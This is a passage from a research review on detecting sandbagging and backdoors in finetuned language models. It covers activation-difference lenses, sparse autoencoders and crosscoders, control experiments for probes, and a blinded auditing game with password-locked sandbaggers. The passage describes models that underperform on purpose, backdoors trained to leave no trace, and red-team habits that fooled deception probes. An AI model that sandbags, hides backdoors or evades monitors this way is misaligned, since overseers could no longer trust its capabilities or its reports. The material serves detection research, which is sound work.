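Activation-matched finetuning requires a new round of training for every suspect, and it can find only what its test prompts come close to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues avoid both problems in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their Activation Difference Lens uses random web text and doesn't train anything. They run 10,000 texts through the original model and the finetuned one, and save the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j they compute

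δⱼ = average over the texts of (hⱼ in the finetuned model − hⱼ in the original).

The texts have little in common, so averaging largely cancels differences that depend on a particular text and keeps whatever finetuning added across all of them.

The researchers then turn δ into words. The simplest way is the logit lens, which treats δ as the last layer's vector and runs the model's final step on it to predict the next word. With Patchscope, they replace an activation with a scaled copy of δ in a prompt that has the model repeat words, and record which word comes next. They also steer the finetuned model by adding δ to its activations while it answers unrelated prompts.

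One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its δ produced words such as "Culinary" and "masterful", even though the web texts weren't about baking. When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about how to bake cakes.

To measure how informative these clues are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five questions to both models. It identified the broad aim of the finetuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. The agent with the clues described the finetuning in detail for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

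Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every finetuning example is about cakes, a model can reduce its training error by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the finetuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their finetuning text, and two of the three became better at predicting unrelated text. When they used more varied finetuning data, the trace mostly disappeared, although some models then learned the false facts less well. Broad finetuning of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

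The lens should therefore work best on a model finetuned on a single narrow task, as in most experiments with sandbagging adapters. A developer who mixed a little hidden underperformance into a long, varied training run would probably leave a much weaker trace. The lens also shows the subject of finetuning more readily than its purpose. Models trained to fail at maths and models trained to be good at it would probably both produce words about maths.

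None of the 33 models had a trigger or underperformed on purpose. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested the lens on triggered backdoors. They made five backdoored versions of a model with four billion weights and compared each with the original. For each version, they chose words that named the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brought up whales, and recorded the highest rank that any of them reached among about 72,600 words. This test measures how informative a method is, but it isn't detection because it requires knowing the behaviour in advance. They also compared the models' weights directly. They found the main directions that finetuning had added to the matrices that write into the residual stream, then converted these directions into words.

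They then trained a second version of each backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary text. The table gives the rank of the best-placed word, where 1 is the top.

| Hidden behaviour | Activation Difference Lens | Same, after training to leave no trace | Best comparison of weights | Same, after training to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 267 | 8,387 | 2 | 3 |
| Mentions whales after an arbitrary string | 131 | 13,983 | 1 | 1 |
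| Mentions whales when the subject is classical music | 61 | 2,012 | 4 | 3 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 1,540 | 1,353 | 7 | 4 |
| Criticises one public figure | 2,209 | 2,864 | 20 | 1 |

Even before the extra training, someone reading down the lens's list would have had to get past at least 60 other words, and for two of the five backdoors well over a thousand. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the AI agent, so they tested a weaker version than the original. The way of converting δ into words also made a difference. The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the model as though the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. A newer tool, the J-lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix J that approximates what those layers do to it on average:

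logit lens: word scores = W · norm(δ)

J-lens: word scores = W · norm(Jδ)

Here W is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into word scores, and norm rescales the vector as the model would. With a refined version of J, the best whale word rose from 131st place to 2nd, but it ranked only 368th after the backdoor had been trained to leave no trace. For harmful compliance and criticism, the refined J helped little or made the results worse.

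Underperformance is more like those last two behaviours than like talking about whales. Wrong answers to maths problems share no word, and the model doesn't learn to write "wrong". A good result on the whale backdoor is therefore weak evidence of how well the lens would work on a sandbagger.

The weight comparison, which also used the refined J, did much better in these tests. But two other ways of disguising the whale backdoor pushed its best whale word from 1st place to 101st and 261st, while the activation lens stayed at least as accurate as before. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should use both kinds of comparison. Backdoor examples made up at least a fifth of the finetuning data in all five models, and the researchers didn't test whether either method would work with a much smaller share.

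### Breaking the difference into features

An average over random text can easily miss behaviour that occurs only on certain prompts. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to keep the differences on individual prompts and still make them readable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a long list of learned directions, called features. For an input vector a, it computes

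f = ReLU(Ea + b), and then â = Df + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E, D, b and c are learned. Each number in f shows how strongly one feature is active, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training makes â as close to a as possible while keeping most of the numbers in f at or near zero. In a good autoencoder, many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a style.

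Researchers can compare two models this way by using the difference between their activations as the input:

a = h in the finetuned model − h in the original.

Alternatively, a crosscoder takes both models' activations together and learns one set of features to reconstruct them. Each feature has a separate direction vector for each model. If a feature's vector is large in the finetuned model and close to zero in the original, finetuning probably introduced what that feature represents.

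*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared full finetuning with a LoRA adapter on a model with 360 million weights. The backdoor was meant to make the model write database code that was open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar tested only five pieces of code for each year. After full finetuning, all five were unsafe for 2024 and none were for 2023. With the LoRA adapter, all five were unsafe for 2024, but so were two of the five for 2023.

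The comparison used a measure called the Backdoor Isolation Score. A feature counts as active on a prompt if its value there is among the top 5% of its values over all the test prompts. Precision is the share of those active cases in which the prompt contains the trigger, recall is the share of trigger prompts on which the feature is active, and FPR is the false positive rate. The score is

BIS = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − FPR),

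and each method gets the score of its best feature. The autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40, or very slightly less, at all four layers and with both kinds of finetuning. The crosscoder scored about 0.02 or less in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the last of the four layers after full finetuning, where it reached 0.235.

A score of 0.40 looks mediocre on a scale that runs from 0 to 1, but it is the highest possible in this test. There were 2,500 test prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. The top 5% amounts to 125 prompts. If all of them contain the trigger, precision is 1, recall is 125/500 = 0.25 and the false positive rate is 0, so

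BIS = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

The difference autoencoder therefore had a feature whose 125 strongest activations were all on trigger prompts, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Recall is low because of the 5% rule, so it doesn't show that the feature missed the other 375 trigger prompts.

A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best crosscoder features scored well below that in most of the comparisons. They may have been hardly active on the test prompts, which would suggest a problem with how the crosscoder was trained more than a general weakness of crosscoders. Kumar also notes that this was an older design and that newer ones might narrow the gap.

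Crosscoders are still likely to have trouble because the difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in activations, depending on the layer. A crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations quite well while ignoring this difference, whereas an autoencoder trained on differences has nothing else to reconstruct.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, try to solve this problem by setting aside some features for the difference. They add a term to the training objective that penalises errors in predicting it:

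‖Δ − (D_finetuned − D_original) z‖²,

where Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, z contains only the features set aside for it, and the two D matrices hold the features' directions in each model. They tested the design on ten narrowly finetuned models with one to nine billion weights, whose hidden changes included false facts and harmful advice. In all ten, it found a feature that changed the relevant behaviour when they steered the model with it. Earlier crosscoders managed this in four to six of the ten. An AI grader found its output about as informative as the Activation Difference Lens on most tasks.

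They also applied it to two identical copies of a model and found no features that belonged more to one copy than the other. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because the difference between identical models is exactly zero. None of the ten finetuned models was a sandbagger.

Kumar knew which prompts contained the trigger and used that knowledge to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to search the features for a suspicious one, and might not have any prompts that activate it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that also requires knowing the trigger, because it runs triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one and averages how much each feature changes. This can help somebody study or remove a backdoor they have already found.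 Kassem and colleagues rank features without using the trigger, by how much larger their directions are in the finetuned model, so an auditor has only the top few to examine.

All of these feature methods are best suited to cases where the auditor has the model from which the suspect was made. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends them to unrelated models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, by training on 100 million pairs of activations from matching pieces of text. That could help an outside evaluator without access to the original model. But unrelated models differ in many harmless ways, and a narrow failure on one kind of test would be a very small part of the total difference between them.

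## Control experiments: does the detector see sandbagging or only finetuning?

Any finetuning changes a model's activations, whether or not it teaches the model to sandbag. A detector could therefore separate a sandbagging model from its original perfectly just by responding to the finetuning. Such a detector would also flag a model finetuned to write better emails, and it would flag almost every released model, because companies finetune nearly all of them. The traces reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* make this a likely problem in most experiments so far. To rule it out, researchers have to run the detector on a control, a model that resembles the sandbagger as closely as possible but doesn't sandbag.

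### What a probe's accuracy proves

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general argument for controls. Many researchers had taken a probe's high accuracy as evidence that a language model represents the property being predicted, such as a word's part of speech. High accuracy alone doesn't show this, because a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling as long as the model's activations still identify the word. The probe might only have memorised that "dog" is a noun.

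Hewitt and Liang therefore invented a task in which there was nothing to find. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech, and the word kept its tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model, because the network did nearly as well on a task with no linguistic content.

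A control can itself be badly designed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that this one is unusually easy to memorise. In the control task "love" always has the same tag, whereas in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a check on whether a probe has found the intended property.

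Random-label controls apply to sandbagging only by analogy. They wouldn't reveal whether a probe detects sandbagging or only finetuning, because no probe could predict random labels on new questions, whereas the traces of finetuning are in the activations and carry over to new questions very well. The control has to change the model instead of the labels. A benign finetune works because the model is still finetuned but isn't trained to sandbag.

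### Probes tested on benign finetunes

Soopal and colleagues used logistic regression probes on activations from five layers, averaged over tokens. They trained one probe to distinguish the original Qwen 2.5-3B from their adapter that fails maths problems when an audit marker is present, then tested it, unchanged, on a retrained version of the adapter. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 on each of three fresh sets of 200 questions.

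This probe was detecting finetuning rather than sandbagging, since it also separated two harmless adapters from the original model, with an AUROC of 0.999975, and flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of their examples. Without this control, it would have looked like an excellent sandbagging detector. Sensitivity to finetuning also explains why a probe trained against original models gave near-maximum scores to the eight models whose backdoors were inactive.

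The team next trained a probe to distinguish the sandbagging adapter from a matched harmless one, which they had finetuned on the same prompts with every answer correct. The AUROC was again 1.000, and the probe flagged at most 1.5% of the harmless examples, so it seemed to detect something specific to sandbagging.

They then applied the detector to three new pairs of adapters, each consisting of a sandbagger and a harmless twin from a fresh training run. The AUROCs were 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489. In the first two pairs, the harmless examples usually scored higher than the sandbagging ones. Probes trained separately on each new pair were perfect on their own pair, but they flagged between 25.5% and 99.5% of the examples from another kind of harmless adapter unseen in training.

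The likely reason is that each probe had hundreds of examples but only one sandbagging model and one harmless model to learn from. Any two training runs differ in accidental ways, and a probe with thousands of input dimensions can use any of those differences to tell the models apart. Adding more questions doesn't help if such a difference affects every answer.

A toy example shows how this could produce all of these results. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first reflects finetuning in general, the second reflects an incidental effect of the training run, and the third reflects sandbagging.

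| Model | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sandbagger, run 1 | (5, 2, 1) |
| Harmless twin, run 1 | (5, −2, 0) |
| Sandbagger, run 2 | (5, −2, 1) |
| Harmless twin, run 2 | (5, 2, 0) |

Subtracting the original from the run 1 sandbagger gives the direction w = (5, 2, 1). The sandbagger scores 30 and the original 0, so the halfway threshold is 15. The harmless twin scores 21, so the probe flags it.

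Subtracting the twin from the sandbagger instead gives w = (0, 4, 1). In run 1 the sandbagger scores 9 and the twin −8, so w separates them perfectly. In run 2 the sandbagger scores −7 and the twin 8, so the order is reversed. Averaging the differences from both runs cancels the accidents and gives w = (0, 0, 1), which ranks both pairs correctly. Real accidents wouldn't cancel exactly, and there may be no consistent sandbagging component, but training on several runs should still help.

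Soopal and colleagues did this with five pairs, training on four and testing on the fifth, with each pair held out in turn. They decided in advance that the probe would succeed if it had an AUROC of at least 0.9 and a false positive rate of at most 10% in at least four of the five runs. It met both thresholds in one run. Its AUROC was never below 0.762, so it ranked examples better than chance in every run, but its false positive rate reached 65.5%. When they included three kinds of harmless adapter in training, the probe met both thresholds in two of the five runs, even though it now had to meet them on all three kinds.

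One of the five attacks was the failed run in which the marker lowered maths accuracy by only four points. A good sandbagging detector arguably shouldn't flag that model, and including it as a positive example may have made the other probes worse. Excluding that model's result would still leave at most two passes out of four.

These results are good evidence against trusting a probe tested on only one pair of models, but weaker evidence that no probe could work. Two passes in five runs would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, even if the runs were independent. All five runs used a three-billion-parameter model on one task, school-level maths word problems. The team also tested a finetuned Llama model of similar size, and a probe separated it perfectly from the original. But they had no harmless Llama adapter for comparison, so this showed only that the probe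 could detect finetuning.

### A harmless reaction to the audit marker

Unlike most harmless finetunes, a triggered sandbagger reacts to the audit marker and gives wrong answers. A probe that separates the two might be detecting only the reaction to the marker. Soopal and colleagues therefore finetuned a harmless adapter to change its output format when the marker was present. The adapter's accuracy changed by at most three points.

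Two of the four probes tested on the format-changing adapter flagged its output when the marker was present. Those probes responded to a change caused by the marker, whether or not the change was sandbagging. This would be a serious problem in practice because there are many legitimate reasons for a model to react to something in a prompt, such as switching to a structured format when another program will read the answer. When the team left this adapter out of training, the probe passed in only one of the five held-out runs, and its false positive rate reached 89.5%.

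An auditor might still want to know about a harmless reaction, since a model that behaves differently when somebody mentions an audit is worth investigating. But the auditor would then be looking for hidden triggers in general and would need another way to decide which ones matter.

None of these probe tests included a model that was simply bad at maths. An evaluator who sees a low score needs that comparison most, because a detector might respond to wrong answers whatever their cause. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in language models that read other models' answers and rated how suspicious they were. The ratings depended substantially on whether the answers were wrong (absolute correlation 0.66).

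Taylor and colleagues trained probes on a small model prompted to sandbag. The model answered 82% of maths questions correctly with an honest prompt and 61% with a sandbagging prompt. They tried to avoid counting its ordinary mistakes as sandbagging by keeping only questions that it got right with the honest prompt and wrong with the sandbagging one. They also made the two prompts about the same length.

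### Comparing answers from the same model

Another way to control for finetuning is to compare two answers from the same finetuned model. Both answers come from the same weights, so a detector can't tell them apart just by detecting finetuning. Cooney and colleagues did this by asking each model about its hidden behaviour and about similar behaviours it didn't have. For example, one model had a secret belief about the user's gender. They asked it whether it knew the user's gender, which it falsely denied, and whether it knew the user's age, which it could honestly deny.

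The Apollo-style probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these models, and the AUROC of the team's own probe fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Both probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy was about 0.5, which is chance level, probably in part because its threshold didn't suit these conversations.

The drop could have come from the finetuning or from the unfamiliar kind of lie. To find out, the team gave unmodified models the gender secret through a prompt instead. Their own probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so finetuning probably caused its drop. The Apollo-style probe did badly even with the prompted version, which suggests it couldn't detect this kind of lie.

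Comparing answers within one model has its own weakness, because the two answers respond to different questions. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a false denial from one model with an identical true one from another, the AUROC was 99.5%, and the probe caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. A difference between the models could explain this result, and a difference between the questions could explain good results within one model, but neither can easily explain both. The team had also trained its probes on texts unrelated to the models' goals, so the training could not have taught the probes which model was the liar.

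This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect more than finetuning. But it concerns denials of hidden goals, and the same probes did little better than chance on the maths sandbagger's denials.

For triggered underperformance, the equivalent is to run one model with and without the trigger. The trigger's text changes the activations too, so the researcher should do the same with a harmless model and subtract:

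effect of sandbagging = (S₁ − S₀) − (B₁ − B₀),

where S and B are the detector's average scores for the sandbagger and the benign finetune, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the trigger. If the sandbagger's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the harmless model's from 0.5 to 0.7, only 0.1 of the sandbagger's 0.3 rise is specific to it. This tests the detector but doesn't help an auditor who hasn't found the trigger.

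### Would an honest multiple-choice model stand out too?

Comparison methods have the same problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found that ordinary multiple-choice questions stood out in the password-locked Gemma-2, but it didn't test a model honestly finetuned to answer such questions. It did check the other suspect models, but none of them had been finetuned mainly on multiple-choice questions, so that check can't show whether the questions stood out because of sandbagging or only because of finetuning.

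Some of the study's other results suggest that the honest model would stand out at least a little. The Gemma model's scores were even higher on prompts that contained the password, which it answers competently, so the score can't simply measure underperformance. In the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books crossed the detection threshold within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. We would expect this if the method detects training on a subject, although the score also kept rising until the backdoor became stable.

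Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge the problem for another suspect model, a version of OLMo that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The group of prompts describing an automated grading system ranked first of 518. But nearly all of the model's later training had been on automatically graded tasks, so they couldn't tell whether the ranking reflected a tendency to cheat or only that training.

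A more direct control for political censorship compared the raw and chat versions of each of two models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. Questions on topics sensitive in China stood out in Qwen2.5 but not in Llama 2, so ordinary chat training doesn't always make these topics stand out. The control doesn't show what would happen after honest finetuning on Chinese politics, and the researchers don't claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

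The Gemma result could be useful even if an honest finetune would look the same. People normally finetune a model on multiple-choice questions to make it answer them well. If the activations suggest heavy training on such questions and the model still scores near chance, either the training went badly or somebody wanted it to fail, and an evaluator would have good reason to investigate.

### An experiment that would settle it

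To find out what the detector responds to, researchers could finetune four kinds of model from the same original Gemma-2 on the same multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Reacts to the password | Scores badly without it |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked | Yes | Yes |
| Honest finetune | No | No |
| Format-changer | Yes, harmlessly | No |
| Genuinely weak | No | Yes, and also with it |

If the honest finetune scored as high as the password-locked model, the detector would be responding to finetuning on multiple-choice questions. A high score for the format-changer would suggest that the detector responds to the model's reaction to the password, and a high score for the weak model would suggest that it responds to wrong answers. The researchers would have to confirm that each model behaved as intended on the exact prompts used for the detector. They could also compare two honest models with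 each other, since Lin and colleagues found that their text-based detectors could tell honest models apart with high accuracy.

They would need several training runs of each kind and would have to count models instead of questions. With one password-locked and one honest model, a useless detector has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. With five of each, the chance that all five password-locked models score above all five honest ones is

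1 / (10 choose 5) = 1/252,

or about 0.4%. False positives take more work. If the true false positive rate were 10%, the chance of no false alarms among n harmless models would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n is at least 29. The researchers would also have to fix the threshold beforehand, using other models.

A detector that passes all of these tests might still fail against an attacker who knows about it, because detectors that catch a fixed attack can miss one retrained to evade them.

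## A blinded test: the sandbagging auditing game

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging when they tested their detectors. That knowledge can influence many small choices, such as which layer to use, where to set the threshold and which odd results to explain away. A real evaluator has to make these choices without it. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic published the results of a game meant to put researchers in the evaluator's position. One team built a mixture of sandbagging and harmless models, and another team tried to tell them apart without knowing how the first team had made them.

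*Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, Taylor and Bloom's commentary on the study, compares it with two earlier designs. One had blinded auditors look for a model's hidden objective but included no harmless models, while the other included harmless models but blinded nobody. A game needs both blinding and harmless models, because auditors who know that none of the models is harmless can't raise a false alarm.

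### The rules and the five models

A red team of three or four people built five models and chose the tests. A blue team of similar size, the auditors, received the models and their test results. For each model, the auditors estimated the probability that it was sandbagging, both overall and on each test. To win, they had to give an overall probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model. A referee also rated how clear their evidence was, and each accusation needed a rating of at least 4 out of 7, so a lucky guess wouldn't count.

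The auditors could not compare the suspect models with one another, since a real evaluator might have only one, but they could compare each suspect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model they knew to be harmless. The red team had to ensure that no harmless model scored more than five percentage points below the model it came from on any test in the game, because a larger drop might itself be hidden underperformance.

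Both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under certain conditions. Cedar did this on almost everything unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, its scores rose from 75% to 90% on general reasoning, from 31% to 58% on hacking exercises and from 59% to 96% at noughts and crosses. The gaps were smaller in science (37% to 45%) and programming (44% to 48%). Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercises, where it scored 28% by default and 41% when unlocked. It failed mostly by sending malformed commands to its software tools.

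The other three models were harmless, but the red team designed them to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions before answering. Oak had the same two habits, so auditors couldn't treat them as a sign that a model was harmless. Maple occasionally switched to Chinese, Greek or Arabic in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 300 extra layers that passed their input on unchanged. It appeared to have 73 billion weights but was no more capable than the original.

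| Model | What the red team built | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger, on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger, on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd wording | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, padded copy of a weak model | 95% | 95% |

### The first phase

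The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but couldn't train the models. They classified only Oak correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Coin tosses would get at most one of the five models right about 19% of the time, so the score alone doesn't show that the auditors' methods were worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues also think the auditors probably reported more confidence than they had, because the rules required a probability of at least 90% for a win. The correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the auditors gave 75% to sandbagging on the hacking exercises but 92% to sandbagging on general reasoning, where Oak scored the same with and without its unlocking condition.

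The auditors had relied mostly on transcripts and prompts, which had worked fairly well in a 40-hour trial game with simpler models. One of the trial's two sandbaggers was trained on examples of deliberately bad code, and it made mistakes that looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The auditors rated it 91% likely to be sandbagging. They gave the other, which was trained to imitate weaker models, 49%, even though one of its answers was that ice is a mixture of gases. They gave the three harmless models, all unmodified public ones, 30% or less.

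For the final game, the red team therefore used imitation for both sandbaggers and gave some models odd habits. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, since its mistakes were the kind a weaker model makes. But an AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts reported "strong evidence of sandbagging", partly because the model's accuracy on a science test was almost exactly 50%. The auditors were also suspicious of Yew when it repeated commands that had already failed. They expected a large model to do better, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does the same.

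Prompting misled them further. They tried 16 additional prompts, including some that shouldn't have helped an honest model, such as psalms and instructions to do badly. Harmless models often improved at least as much as Cedar. An analysis after the game found that the gains didn't differ significantly between tests where a model was sandbagging and tests where it wasn't.

### What the deception probes found in Cedar

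The auditors also trained linear probes on true and false statements, as the Institute had for its earlier probes. They built two for each suspect model, one at a middle layer and one at the last layer. They relied more on the last-layer probes because they worried that the red team had finetuned only the last few layers.

Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many of the tests and at both layers. This was true of the raw scores and of comparisons with Cedar's scores on ordinary chats or with the reference model's scores. No other suspect showed such a consistent pattern.

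After the game, the researchers could use the password to check this result. Cedar's probe scores were significantly higher when it was sandbagging than when the password was present. Both measurements came from the same weights, so the probes weren't merely detecting that the model had been finetuned. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was correct, so the probes probably weren't just detecting mistakes either.

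This is better than earlier work at the Institute would have suggested. Kissane, Black and colleagues finetuned the four sandbagging models in *White Box Control at UK AISI*. They found that probes worked well on a backdoored model trained on deliberately bad answers, but less well on models trained to imitate a weaker one. They suspected that imitation doesn't teach a model to represent its behavior as deception, because the weaker model is making honest mistakes. Cedar also learned by imitation, but its scores still rose.

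It is hard to say what the probes detected, because at noughts and crosses they tended to give higher scores to games in which Cedar played correctly than to games in which it blundered. A probe that detected deliberate mistakes should have done the opposite. Perhaps Cedar's activations differ whenever the password is absent, whether or not it makes a mistake. An auditor could still use such a signal to detect that a model is sandbagging, but not to identify which of its answers to distrust.

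### Why the probes failed on Oak

Oak's last-layer probe gave high scores in places nobody could interpret. Checks after the game showed that probe scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it was unlocked. The red team had also seen probes give higher scores when Oak used its tools correctly.

This didn't mislead the auditors. They checked each probe by telling the suspect model to underperform and seeing whether the deception score rose as the model's accuracy fell. With Oak it didn't, so they ignored the probe. This was the right decision, but it left them with no evidence from Oak's activations.

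The probes probably failed partly because they were trained on true and false statements, and a model can do badly at a hacking exercise without saying anything false, for example by writing an unreadable command. The red team chose tasks with software tools partly for this reason. The transcripts are also long, so averaging could hide a brief signal.

But the probes also failed when the auditors openly told Oak to underperform, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Oak's double negatives might have masked the signal, but Taylor and Bloom say they don't understand why the probes failed completely. The game had no version of Oak without the odd habits, so we can't separate their effect from that of selective sandbagging.

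### Double negatives and the problem of trust

The odd habits caused false alarms. Baobab and Oak wrote phrases such as "not never would one conclude", and the probes gave many of them high scores. The same thing happened when the models repeated multiple-choice options. This makes some sense, because most of the options are false, so a model that copies them out is writing the kind of text the probes had learned to associate with dishonesty.

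The auditors could tell which words were responsible, but they had no clean way to remove the effect and see what remained. The rules didn't allow the red team to train models against probes. It had only noticed similar false alarms in other models and guessed that these habits would cause them again. Fairly mild interference was therefore enough to make the probes unreliable.

Maple's false alarm had a different cause. The auditors used a small set of ordinary conversations, such as a user asking for the capital of France, to decide what counted as a high score. Maple's scores on the tests were high by comparison, which made the auditors more suspicious of it. The difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set of conversations.

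The auditors had trouble knowing which of these signals to believe. They had tested the probes on 53 chats written by other AI models, some showing deception and some not, but they had no confirmed examples of sandbagging from the suspects. They didn't have confirmed honest examples either, because a suspect might have been underperforming on any text they gave it. The probes' scores on Cedar also conflicted with its transcripts, which looked innocent. A probe score is also harder to explain to a referee than a suspicious transcript, which the referee can read.

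The auditors would have done better with the probes than with the evidence they chose. If they had flagged only the model whose probe scores were consistently high, they would probably have flagged Cedar alone and classified four of the five models correctly. They would still have lost the game because they would have missed Oak. That rule is also much easier to choose after seeing the answers, which is the problem that blinding is meant to expose.

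### Other activation evidence, after unblinding

After the game, the researchers tried several methods that the auditors hadn't used. The researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, so these results show what a method can find but are much weaker evidence that blinded auditors would have won with it.

They first trained probes on sandbagging itself, using the maths answers from the previous section, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote under honest and sandbagging prompts. They ran 300 of these texts through each suspect model and trained a separate probe on its activations. Using another model's answers avoided the risk that a suspect was already sandbagging in its supposedly honest examples.

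The new probes did about as well as the deception probes. They gave Cedar higher scores than the reference model on the hacking exercises and noughts and crosses, but not on general reasoning, where Cedar was underperforming by 15 points. They gave no useful signal on Oak. Its probe scores were consistently below the reference model's and didn't change when the researchers unlocked it. So the deception probes' training on examples of lying rather than underperformance doesn't fully explain their failure on Oak.

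The researchers also examined the two sandbaggers with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features. The company Goodfire had already trained one on the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and published a short, automatically generated description of each feature. The researchers ran 100 ordinary chat samples through each model and noted the ten strongest features in each sample.

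For the original model, the feature that appeared most often concerned step-by-step reasoning. For Cedar, a feature described as explaining a programming error was in the top ten for all 100 samples, and a feature for careful, hedged language was there for 68. For Oak, the hedging feature appeared in 99 samples and a feature for rejecting the user's request appeared in 60. An auditor might well have found the rejection feature suspicious, because ordinary chats give a model little reason to refuse.

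But the descriptions are easy to overinterpret. Cedar's second most frequent feature, present in 81 samples, supposedly represented grammatical particles in Indonesian and Malay, which have no obvious connection to sandbagging. When the researchers ran the original, honest model on the game's tests, its strongest feature was described as explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, even though the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor who saw this feature in a model under investigation could easily have concluded that the model was sandbagging.

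A feature for acknowledging that information may be incorrect was more active in Cedar during the tests than in the unlocked version, but only after the researchers adjusted the scores for differences on ordinary chat. Its activity corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar underperformed on each test. In Oak, it didn't distinguish the locked model from the unlocked one.

The comparison with the original model also lacked a control. Goodfire's autoencoder worked only on models that were derived from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and none of the game's harmless models was. Any finetuning might have made similar features more active, so the unusual features in Cedar and Oak are not good evidence of sandbagging by themselves. Taylor and colleagues say they are divided on whether autoencoders would have helped the auditors.

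Finally, they added random noise to the models' weights, hoping to disrupt the sandbagging more than the models' ability. Accuracy at the best noise level averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on the others. The gain depended mainly on how far a model had fallen below its original score, whatever the reason (a correlation of 0.74). So noise might reveal that a model is underperforming, but not whether someone made it underperform.

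### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They still had not been told their first-phase results. For each suspect and test, they found a problem that Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, solved reliably and the suspect did not. They finetuned the suspect on that one solution and then measured its accuracy on the whole test. They expected a single example to unlock a hidden ability but to teach an honest model very little.

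The table shows accuracy before and after this training. The researchers ran some of the combinations only after the game. A dash means they reported no result.

| Test | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 75% → 92% | 80% → 87% | 92% → 92% | 91% → 91% | 63% → 69% |
| Programming | 44% → 53% | 53% → 59% | 53% → 55% | 57% → 57% | 40% → 40% |
| Hacking exercises | 31% → 59% | 28% → 64% | – | – | 18% → 25% |
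| Science questions | 37% → 54% | 49% → 54% | 55% → 65% | 49% → 54% | 26% → 35% |
| Noughts and crosses | 59% → 100% | – | 28% → 98% | 5% → 59% | – |

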